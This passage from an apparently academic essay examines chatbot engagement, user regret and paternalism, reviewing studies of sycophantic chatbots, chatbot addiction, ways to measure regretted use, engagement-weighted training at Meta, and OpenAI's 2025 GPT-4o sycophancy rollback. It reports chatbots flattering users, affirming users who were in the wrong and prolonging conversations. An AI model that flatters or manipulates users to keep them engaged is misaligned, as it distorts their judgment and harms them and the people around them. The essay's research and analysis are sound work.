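Chatbots can also attract people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, affects the way people handle conflicts with others. They first tested 11 language models, which affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

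The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds with a chatbot. The chatbot affirmed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the rest had done. On seven-point scales, the people who received affirmation were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. The effects on judgment were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts, which involved 1,605 people.

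These participants liked the chatbot and wanted to use it again, so the experiment does not show people wanting a chatbot they don't like. The evidence of harm is more direct than in the other experiments, because the chatbot changed how people judged their own conduct. How much it changed their lives is unknown, because Cheng and colleagues did not check who went on to apologise. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, however, 75 percent of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of the others.

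The "dependence" in the paper's title is a stated intention to return after one interaction, which is much weaker than what the word usually means. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may reflect people's reluctance to return to a chatbot that had criticised them. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

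A developer that discounts only the engagement users regret would miss the harm done by sycophancy, because someone who leaves a conversation surer that she was right has little reason to regret it and would probably endorse it if the developer asked. Some of that harm falls on the friend or partner who never receives an apology. A developer that trains its chatbot to flatter less, partly for that person's sake, is not acting only out of concern for the user, so by Dworkin's definition it is not acting paternalistically.

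The experiments on sycophancy also complicate the results on warmth. In one of them, Cheng and colleagues varied both the chatbot's tone and its verdict, and a warm, human-like tone did not change how people judged their own conduct or how willing they were to make amends. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector changed warmth and sycophancy together. The model scored 37 percent on tests of sycophancy under the strongest cold steering they tried and 89 percent under the strongest warm steering. Some of the attachment in their trial may therefore have been a response to agreement. A developer that wanted to discount engagement won by flattery would have to measure agreement separately, since making the chatbot sound less friendly might not reduce the flattery.

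### The dispute over addiction

If a healthy adult's nightly chatbot use were compulsive, soft paternalism could justify interfering with it even though the person appeared to have chosen it. Some users describe their habit as an addiction. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 334 Reddit entries to distinguish escapist roleplay, attachment to artificial companions and endless pursuit of information. The entries come from people who chose to post about a problem, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

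Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications on trust, attachment, problematic use and dependence in conversations with AI. Only 22 reported relevant original data, and Yan judged that 16 of these provided lower-leverage evidence and the other six moderate-leverage evidence. The review is also limited because Yan selected and graded the studies alone and did not keep complete records of the searches.

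Much of the difficulty comes from the questionnaires. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) explains that researchers often adapt scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or the internet. Questions about craving or withdrawal can then mix emotional and practical dependence. A programmer who becomes anxious when ChatGPT is unavailable may miss its company or may need it to meet a deadline. Other scales focus on emotional attachment and don't test for dependence. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), reports that researchers have treated discomfort or anxiety when the technology is unavailable as evidence of a deeper emotional bond.

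Fang and colleagues' trial is open to this criticism, because its results on dependence and problematic use come from questionnaires of this kind. Kirk and colleagues are more open to criticism over what their "dependency" pattern means, which they infer from falling ratings and rising sadness. They acknowledge that severe dependency involves pursuing something despite harm, and they found no harm of this kind from the warm chatbots. Their warmest version also produced less attachment than the moderately warm one, whereas in known addictions a larger dose usually means more dependence. They suggest that *displacement* may better describe what happens to most people, meaning that the chatbot takes up time they would otherwise spend on something healthier, such as sleep or friends.

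Displacement and addiction give a developer different reasons to act. If a person freely chooses to spend a pleasant but useless evening with a chatbot, interfering for her own good would be hard paternalism. To invoke soft paternalism, the developer would need some sign that she could not stop, or that she misunderstood what she was getting.

Strong attachment to a chatbot would not be enough to show that it does the user little good. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, accepts that a bond with an AI system can support a person's life, and that distress at losing it may be understandable. It proposes the term *AI attachment dysregulation* for cases where a person repeatedly fails to adapt when the relationship changes, and their distress persists or interferes with daily life. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis. To support it, researchers would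 have to show that inability to adapt predicts later trouble better than strength of attachment or general dependence on AI does.

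## How regretted use is identified

A developer that wants to give regretted engagement less weight must first identify it. It can ask people afterwards whether the time was worth it, compare their use with limits they set beforehand, see whether they will accept restrictions on their future use, give them a questionnaire about problematic use, or search their conversations for signs of regret. These methods measure different things, so they often identify different people and sessions.

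### Asking people afterwards

The simplest method is to ask users soon after a session whether they regret it. In *Before You Scroll Again*, participants' phones prompted them when they left a social media app. They rated how much they regretted the session, from 1 to 7, and how the time they had spent compared with what they had intended. Over one week, 21 people rated 1,445 sessions.

About 20 percent of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people, and the rest came from differences between sessions by the same person. A developer that sorted users into those who regret their use and those who don't would therefore miss most of the variation. Running over the intended time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, and controlling for it halved the effect of length. However, participants reported their intended time only after the session, when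 they also reported their regret, so someone who felt bad about a session may have wrongly remembered planning a shorter one.

A developer also needs a cut-off to turn ratings into labels. The researchers counted a session as regretful if the person rated it above their own median. This allows for differences in how people use the scale, but it means that someone who never gives a rating above 2 can still have regretful sessions, while a fixed cut-off of 5 would give that person none.

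The answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, asked participants directly about regret, but only about the information they had shared and the decisions they had made. Neither of two kinds of personalisation made a detectable difference to the regret they reported. Users may still regret the time they spent with a chatbot even if they don't regret what they told it.

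### The same month, judged twice

Regret also changes with time. Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, studied choices between duty and pleasure, such as whether to work or relax. They found that guilt about indulgence fades while the feeling of having missed out grows, so people come to regret their self-discipline more. In Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed*, college students said that they had relaxed too much during a recent winter break but had studied too much during the previous year's. Those were two different holidays, so this comparison alone can't show that any student's regrets changed.

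Suppose the woman who stays up until two has 20 conversations with a companion chatbot in April. The developer asks her about each one the same evening and again a month later.

| Conversations | What she did | Answer that evening | Answer a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stayed up until two writing a story with the chatbot | Regretted | Endorsed |
| 5 | Talked to the chatbot after turning down an evening with friends | Endorsed | Regretted |
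| 5 | Asked practical questions for ten minutes | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Total regretted | | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Which conversations a user regrets can depend on when the developer asks her. On the late nights, she feels guilty about her lost sleep, but a month later the guilt has gone and she is fond of the story. On the evenings she turned her friends down, she is relieved to be at home and misses them only later. The developer therefore identifies half as many regretted conversations from the later survey as from the first, and none of the same ones, although the logs are identical. If the developer asked only one question about April as a whole, she might say the month had been fine, and none of the 20 conversations would count as regretted.

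A developer can't predict from Kivetz and Keinan's finding which way the answers will move, because a chatbot can be the indulgence, as on the late nights, or the reason she missed a different pleasure. When surveyed on the evening itself, she can't know whether her friends will stop inviting her, and when surveyed a month later, she may have forgotten how tired she was. Whether either answer should override her choice is a separate question.

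Users' opinions of a chatbot can also shift. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had an AI companion talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their perceptions of it and of their own companions began to converge. A survey in the first week would have recorded their opinions while the relationship was still forming.

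### Limits set in advance

A developer can avoid relying on users' memory by asking them beforehand how long they want to spend, then counting the minutes they go over. Users' willingness to accept a limit they can't easily undo is stronger evidence than a survey answer. Someone who expects to choose well every evening gains nothing from a lock on her phone and may be worse off with one, so a person who wants the lock presumably expects to make choices that she now disapproves of.

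The model for this approach is a social media experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). It recorded the time about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could set a daily limit for each app. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases they could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Having the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have it for three weeks.

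Independently of the limits, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. This reduction alone doesn't show regret, because people may give up time they enjoy for money. A better sign is that 24 percent of participants said they valued the bonus more because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

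The payments also showed that using the apps was habit-forming. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. A habit may reflect learning that benefits the user, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out in *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the experiment. But if a person has trouble stopping, overuse one evening also makes overuse more tempting the next.

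Allcott and colleagues built both effects into a model and estimated that self-control problems accounted for an average of 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 percent. This is an estimate of how much people would cut in the long run, and it depends on assumptions about how demand responds to incentives and how quickly habits fade. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent, so a developer that treated 31 percent of everyone's use as unwanted would be badly wrong about both groups.

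Even an accurate estimate of this kind gives only a number of unwanted minutes and doesn't identify which conversations the developer should discount. In the April example, a midnight limit would catch the ten late nights but none of the evenings when the woman turned down her friends. It would also catch a night when she finished an urgent visa application at one in the morning and was glad she had carried on.

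People who don't expect to use an app more than they want to won't ask for a limit. Participants in the control group repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 4 percent on average, even after a reminder of how much they had used the apps recently. The researchers also helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use, and they suspect that the tool would have had less effect without this help. Low use of a limit that is hard to find in a settings menu is therefore weak evidence of how many people regret their use. A person who regrets most of her ordinary evenings with a companion chatbot might also refuse a lock because she fears needing the chatbot in a crisis.

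### Questionnaires on problematic use

A problematic-use scale scores people by how strongly they agree with a list of statements. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) gave ten such statements to 114 American adults who had taken part in an experiment on AI a year earlier. The statements included opening a chatbot without meaning to, losing sleep over it, putting off necessary tasks, and hiding how much they used it from family, friends or therapists. Each person's score was the average of their ten ratings, from 1 to 5.

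Suh and colleagues adapted the list from an earlier scale and left out a statement about trying to reduce use without success, because it overlapped with another questionnaire in their survey. The omitted statement comes closest to regret, since a person who has tried to cut down has already decided that some of her use is too much. The remaining statements range from losing sleep, which is a harm, to using a chatbot to relieve anxiety, which the person may fully endorse. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily reflect regret, and because it applies to the person as a whole, it can't identify which conversations she regrets.

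Scores for problematic use were low, averaging 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI a year earlier tended to score higher. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for much more of this link than frequency of use did, even among people whose original motives were practical. But the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first.

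Scales can also miss people who think they have a problem. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four described themselves as dependent on chatbots, yet on average they disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales.

The 74 typically used chatbots several times a day and said that their use had increased a lot, while the others typically used them several times a week and reported a small increase. Session length did not reliably separate the groups. Milton and colleagues note that laws on companion chatbots concentrate on long sessions, and suggest that frequency and change in use may be better indicators. They reported only large differences, so they could have missed a smaller one in session length.

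The finding complicates OpenAI's use of return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. A person may come back several times a day because the chatbot helps her, and become dependent on it for the same reason. Many of the young adults used "dependent" to mean that they had handed over schoolwork, decisions or thinking. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so session length might still matter for someone who talks to a companion late into the night. A person can also consider herself dependent without regretting it, as many people who wear glasses do.

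### Signs of regret in the logs

Instead of asking users about every session, developers can collect regret ratings for some sessions and train a program to predict the rest from behaviour. *Before You Scroll Again* tested whether regretted sessions could be predicted from data available before each one began, such as the time of day and recent phone use. The predictions reached the target accuracy for only 5 of 19 participants, with or without smartwatch readings.

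A chatbot developer also has the text of the conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic. They looked for *disempowerment*, which they define as a person ending up with false beliefs, making value judgments that are not authentically her own, or acting against her values.

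A small language model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest for their potential to cause each kind of disempowerment, from none to severe. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, including expressions of regret. To protect users' privacy, the researchers studied patterns using summaries of groups of similar conversations.

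Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development. The model detected signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018 percent.

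Many of the regrets were about messages that Claude had drafted or coached people to write. People sent these messages to partners, relatives or romantic interests, then came back and told Claude that they had immediately regretted sending them or that the messages had not sounded like them. But most people who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own, but above average where users had adopted false beliefs. An immediate rating can therefore reflect regret the user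 already feels, but it may be favourable if the user hasn't yet acted on the advice or hasn't recognised a mistake.

The researchers regard their counts of actual harm as a probable lower bound. They looked at each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same one. Someone who sends a message from the chat and loses a friend over it may never tell Claude. But errors by the model that graded the conversations could inflate the counts. It flagged people acting against their values in 1.8 of every 10,000 conversations, so one false alarm per 10,000 would account for more than half of those cases. The model's grades were within one level of a human's in over 95 percent of test cases, which is not precise enough to rule out that many false alarms.

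This method also finds people who told Claude they regretted acting on its advice, which is different from regretting the time they spent with it.

### Who is missing

Long-term surveys lose many of the people whose answers matter most. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 (37 percent) returned. Most of the others had left the platform the researchers had used to recruit them, possibly for reasons unrelated to chatbots, but the heaviest users were less likely to return. The people who dropped out of Suh and colleagues' study were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and more of them had reported a mental health condition.

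Of the 439 people who returned to Zhang and colleagues' survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. A developer that surveyed only its current users would have missed this quarter of the group. Some may have left because they regretted their use and others because they were bored, but usage logs don't distinguish between the two. Continued use doesn't prove that users endorse it, either. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, participants who recognised harms in the relationship did not give it up.

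Shame can distort the answers in either direction. Participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* said that stigma affected what they could disclose about their companions, and to whom. Someone who hides the relationship from her family may also hide it from a researcher, so her regret never enters the data. If she admits to hiding it, her score on Suh and colleagues' scale goes up, even though she may value the relationship and be hiding it to avoid mockery.

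It can also be hard to tell what a person regrets. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, describes people who were ashamed of the relationship and of being unable to end it. One participant said after leaving, "Part of me wishes that it had never happened at all." A survey would record this as regret, but the regret could be about the hours, the attachment or the secrecy. If it was mainly about the secrecy, the participant might have regretted the same conversations less with more accepting friends.

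## How a developer discounts engagement

Engagement can influence a chatbot at three stages of development. A developer can reward it in training, use it to choose between versions tested on live users, or encourage it through product design, for instance by giving people a prize for coming back every day. The developer can discount engagement at any of these stages.

### In training

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when researchers at Meta changed the weight of one reward signal and left the others unchanged. The signal was the "love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. The researchers chose it partly because it is linked to retention, though a heart is not itself engagement. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the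 second week.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared three versions of the chatbot.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

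Lowering the weight on users' hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 works like a discount on engagement, because the hearts still count, but for less. Han and colleagues favoured 0.1 because it reduced helpfulness less, and regret played no part in their decision.

The model learned to say goodbye as a side effect, because people often send a heart at the end of a conversation. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on a signal linked to retention had produced a chatbot that tended to close conversations, so a developer that lowers the weight of such a signal can't assume that the chatbot will become less clingy and has to check.

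Meta has also trained chatbots for engagement more directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained their main reward model on annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. At one stage, a model wrote several replies to a real user's message, a reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best reply if its score was high enough. To help select these examples, they also predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

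A developer in Meta's position could stop using that prediction, or leave out examples from conversations that users later regretted. Neither step would remove the influence of the annotators, who also judged how engaging the replies were.

Regret is hard to train on because a person usually regrets a visit as a whole, and may do so only the next day, so the developer would have to work out which replies were responsible. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are. Regret would probably be just as hard to predict, so a developer may find it easier to discount engagement when comparing finished versions of the chatbot.

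### In comparisons on live users

In an *A/B test*, a developer randomly assigns some users to a new version and others to the current one, then compares the results. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10 percent of the traffic for a week. They measured how regularly people used the chatbot and, among those who used it, how much they used it. Seven of the eight models they released after the public launch did better than the previous version, by up to 8.8 percent on regularity and 19.4 percent on amount of use.

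Suppose a developer tests two styles of chatbot. Style A stops when it has answered the question, and style B ends each reply with a question of its own. People visit A four times a week and B six times. The developer also surveys them and finds that they endorse 90 percent of their visits to A and 50 percent of their visits to B. An endorsed visit counts as 1 and a regretted visit as *w*:

Score of A = 3.6 + 0.4w

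Score of B = 3 + 3w

| Weight of a regretted visit (w) | Style A | Style B | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | B |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | B |
| 0.1 | 3.64 | 3.3 | A |
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | A |
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 | A |

B wins only if w is above about 0.23. The developer can get the number of visits from the logs and the shares from the survey, but no data can determine w, because it is a value judgement. A developer that thinks a regretted visit is worth nothing will set w at 0, and one that thinks such visits harm people will make it negative. A developer might choose 0.5 because the user wanted the visit at the time and probably enjoyed some of it. One that gives full weight to what people choose will set w at 1, which is equivalent to simply counting visits.

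The result also depends on when the developer surveys users, which could matter more than the value of w. If the developer asked again a month later and users endorsed 60 percent of their visits to B, B's score would be 3.6 + 2.4w, and B would win at any weight above zero.

The measures of success that OpenAI announced in August 2025 leave out time spent but include return visits. Ignoring how long visits last does not discount the ones people regret. If the company counted each return equally, B would score 6 and A would score 4.

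### The sycophancy rollback

A few months earlier, a live comparison had led OpenAI to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

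The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the update from several candidates. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to flatter people. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose HH based on the A/B results.

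Many users complained as soon as the update came out. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use changes over time.

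The rollback didn't remove all the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was one of those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

OpenAI then changed its rules so that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. This veto differs from a discount, under which style B can still win with enough extra visits unless w is zero or negative. If testers veto B for flattering people, extra visits can't change the result.

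### Selecting for retention without training for it

Comparing versions of a chatbot on live users can favour retention even if the developer never rewards it in training. Suppose a company develops 20 updates to make its chatbot faster or more accurate. Ten of them also happen to make it slightly clingier, and the other ten make it slightly less so. The company releases only the updates that increase return visits. If clinginess brings people back and the updates are otherwise equally good, it will release all ten of the clingier ones and none of the others, even if nobody intends or notices this.

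A/B testing puts much weaker pressure on a chatbot than training does, because each test leads to one decision about a whole version, whereas in training the developer scores a huge number of individual replies. Useful changes also bring people back, so some of what the tests select for is good for users. How far a chatbot drifts depends on how many versions the company tests and how much weight it gives return visits when choosing between them.

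HH illustrates the argument but can't show how common the problem is. Training had already made the model sycophantic, and the A/B test didn't stop it. OpenAI's policy of disregarding time spent would not prevent a repeat, because HH did well on return visits, which OpenAI still had a strong incentive to count. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI could have met that goal by making ChatGPT more useful or by attracting new people, but every regretted daily visit would also have counted towards it.

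Ignoring return visits altogether would discard useful information, because people stop using chatbots that don't help them. A developer could instead survey a sample of users from both groups in each test a few weeks later, and release the new version only if endorsed visits had not fallen. This would slow down releases, which a company racing its competitors may be unwilling to accept.

### One average for two kinds of user

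In the comparison between A and B, style B's users were all alike. Suppose instead that half are contented and endorse all six of their weekly visits, and the other half are regretful and endorse none. Style A suits both groups equally well. With w at 0.1, the scores are as follows.

| | Contented users | Regretful users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Everyone gets B | 6.00 | 0.60 | 3.30 |
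| Contented users get B, regretful users get A | 6.00 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

A developer that looks only at the average will give everyone A. The contented users then lose more than a third of their score because of a discount meant to protect other people, although they regretted nothing. If w were 0.5, B would have the higher average, and the regretful users would be worse off instead.

Separate settings for contented and regretful users do better than either style alone and make the choice of w less important. Giving style B to contented users and style A to regretful ones is best for any w below about 0.64. A developer who thinks a regretted visit is worth nothing and one who thinks it is worth half as much as an endorsed visit could therefore agree on the settings.

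OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". The company later let users choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe this as OpenAI giving users control in the hope that they will keep coming back.

Some regretful users would presumably choose B anyway, perhaps late at night. In the example, if all the contented users chose B, separate settings would have a higher average than giving everyone A as long as no more than about three-quarters of the regretful users also chose B. But each regretful user who chose B would be about three points worse off than with A, and the average would not show that loss. The developer would still have to pick a default for people who never open the settings menu.

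Real users are unlikely to divide so neatly. If regret varies mostly from session to session, as in *Before You Scroll Again*, a permanent choice of style would miss much of it. People may want a setting they can change with their mood. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), researchers showed 22 participants the strategies that a chatbot called Day had used with them. Twelve then wanted controls, such as being able to tell Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired".

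### Recommending what people would ideally choose

A developer can also try to learn what each person aspires to, without waiting for her to regret anything or find the right setting. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about articles. Participants rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

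In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the posts. The researchers then recommended one of the remaining ten to each person, chosen by her predicted actual preferences, by her predicted ideal preferences, or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two models would have made different recommendations.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
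|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People offered an article they would ideally read were less likely to choose it and enjoyed it less, but they felt better off afterwards. They were also willing to pay about 19 percent more for the service. These results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which more engagement does not always mean more benefit to the user, and they suggest that a company might not lose customers by giving up some clicks.

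The commercial evidence is thin, though. People's intention to return differed by less than a fifth of a point, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone came back. Participants also had to read the recommended article even if they had turned it down, so that the researchers could compare everyone's reactions. Outside an experiment, people who turn down a worthy article don't benefit from it. Khambatta and colleagues checked whether having chosen the article affected the results, and found no such effect on any of their significant results.

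A chatbot developer could ask similar questions about styles of reply and use the answers as a training reward. Khambatta and colleagues point out that with this approach nobody has to decide what is best for users in general, because each person supplies her own ideal. Somebody still has to decide how much that ideal should count against what she wants now. Losing half a point of enjoyment matters, and a person who says she would ideally read about personal finance may be describing what she thinks she ought to want. The researchers suggest letting users control what an algorithm optimises for, so that they could make this trade-off themselves.

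### In the product

Some features encourage engagement whatever the developer does in training. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) describe how Replika rewards people for logging in on consecutive days. They also describe ChatGPT and Claude ending replies with questions, suggestions or, in ChatGPT's case, a teaser about what it could reveal next. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their AI companions constantly asked follow-up questions. When one man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, it asked him to say more about how he was feeling now.

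A developer can remove a login reward without estimating users' regret. Follow-up questions are harder to deal with because, as Joshi and colleagues accept, users sometimes need them.

If the developer wants to help people stop, it can lower the training reward, but it can also remind them to take a break, let them set their own limits, or cap everyone's use. Removing the chatbot altogether would go further than any of these. The tools differ in how easy they are for users to see and to avoid.

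| Tool | Visibility (1 = most visible) | Avoidability (1 = easiest to avoid) |
|---|---|---|
| User-set limit | 1: she sets it herself | 1: it does nothing unless she turns it on |
| Cap | 2: it stops the conversation | 4: she has to wait or go to another service |
| Break reminder | 3: a message appears, and she may ignore it | 2: she can dismiss it with one tap |
| Lower reward | 4: nothing on the screen shows it | 3: she can ask for a different style, if she notices the change |

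Break reminders are easy to add, but OpenAI took months to add them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers got the idea from the company's study of heavy users, published in March 2025. The researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025, after reports of severe effects on some users.

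OpenAI's break reminder made it easier to keep chatting than to stop. The option to continue was a prominent black button, while the other option was plain text reading "This was helpful". Joshi and colleagues criticise this wording for not making clear that it was the option to stop.

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a dashboard that shows people their habits with Claude. Bonifacic (2026), in *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, compares it to the screen-time tool on a phone. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic’s Reflection Beta Tracks Your Claude Habits*, adds that the dashboard can remind people to log off and lets them decide beforehand what they want from a session. A record of these intentions could help identify use that people regret.

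Evidence on stronger measures comes mostly from other products. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, review earlier work on reminders, time limits and lockouts, mainly in social media. These tools made use more deliberate and reduced mindless scrolling, but also annoyed people. Chen and Gero considered making chatbot users wait a long time for each reply, but rejected the idea because it risked feeling punitive.

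They did test six milder obstacles with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One hid the chatbot's reply again after 15 seconds, and another required prompts of at least 20 words. All six made the tasks take longer, so a developer that measured engagement by session length might conclude that the obstacles had increased it.

Caps are the most intrusive of the four tools. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of AI for people with cognitive impairments, found that caregivers and professionals particularly valued measures such as conversation limits and prompts that interrupt long use. The users themselves did not always welcome interruptions, especially when the chatbot was easier to reach than other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became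 slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for one day. But participants had agreed to stop, and two weeks without any assistant is very different from a nightly cap.

Lowering the training reward for some engagement is milder than a cap on use, but it is much harder for users to object to because they may not know it has happened. A user who reaches a cap knows why the conversation stopped and can complain or cancel her subscription. If her companion chatbot starts asking a little less about her day, she may think she has said something dull. The developer could tell users that it discounts some engagement, publish the weight it uses, and offer the undiscounted style as a setting.

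## Whether later regret justifies overriding an adult's choice

When a developer lowers the reward for late-night conversations, an adult can still open the app whenever she likes and talk for as long as she wants, so she may have no grounds for complaint.

A developer that stops rewarding its model for return visits does not interfere with users' choices, just as a barman who stops refilling glasses unasked still lets his customers order as much as they want. The developer may simply think that return visits are a poor measure of a good answer, which implies no judgement about how anyone should spend an evening. A developer that gives regretted visits a negative weight, so that the chatbot learns to discourage them, is deciding for users how much they should use it, like a barman who secretly waters the drinks so that customers get less than they ordered.

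Many discounts fall in between, because a user can choose only among the replies the model gives her, and a change in training can alter them all. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a test from the philosophers Hausman and Welch, who define autonomy as a person's control over her own evaluations and choices. Influence other than rational persuasion can reduce that control even if it leaves every option open, because the person's actions partly reflect "the tactics of the choice architect". A secret discount that works by making the conversation duller fails this test, as does any earlier training that exploited the user's weaknesses to make the conversation hard to leave. A discount that only undoes such training gives her back some control, and a developer that explains what it is discounting and why comes closer to rational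 persuasion.

Slightly discounting engagement that users regret, and telling them so, is therefore hardly paternalistic. But the developer still needs a reason to count a user's later regret against her original choice.

### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He imagined an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants his desire to abstain to win, and takes the drug against his own will. He also imagined a willing addict, who is content with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Someone who recorded only how often each man took the drug could not tell them apart.

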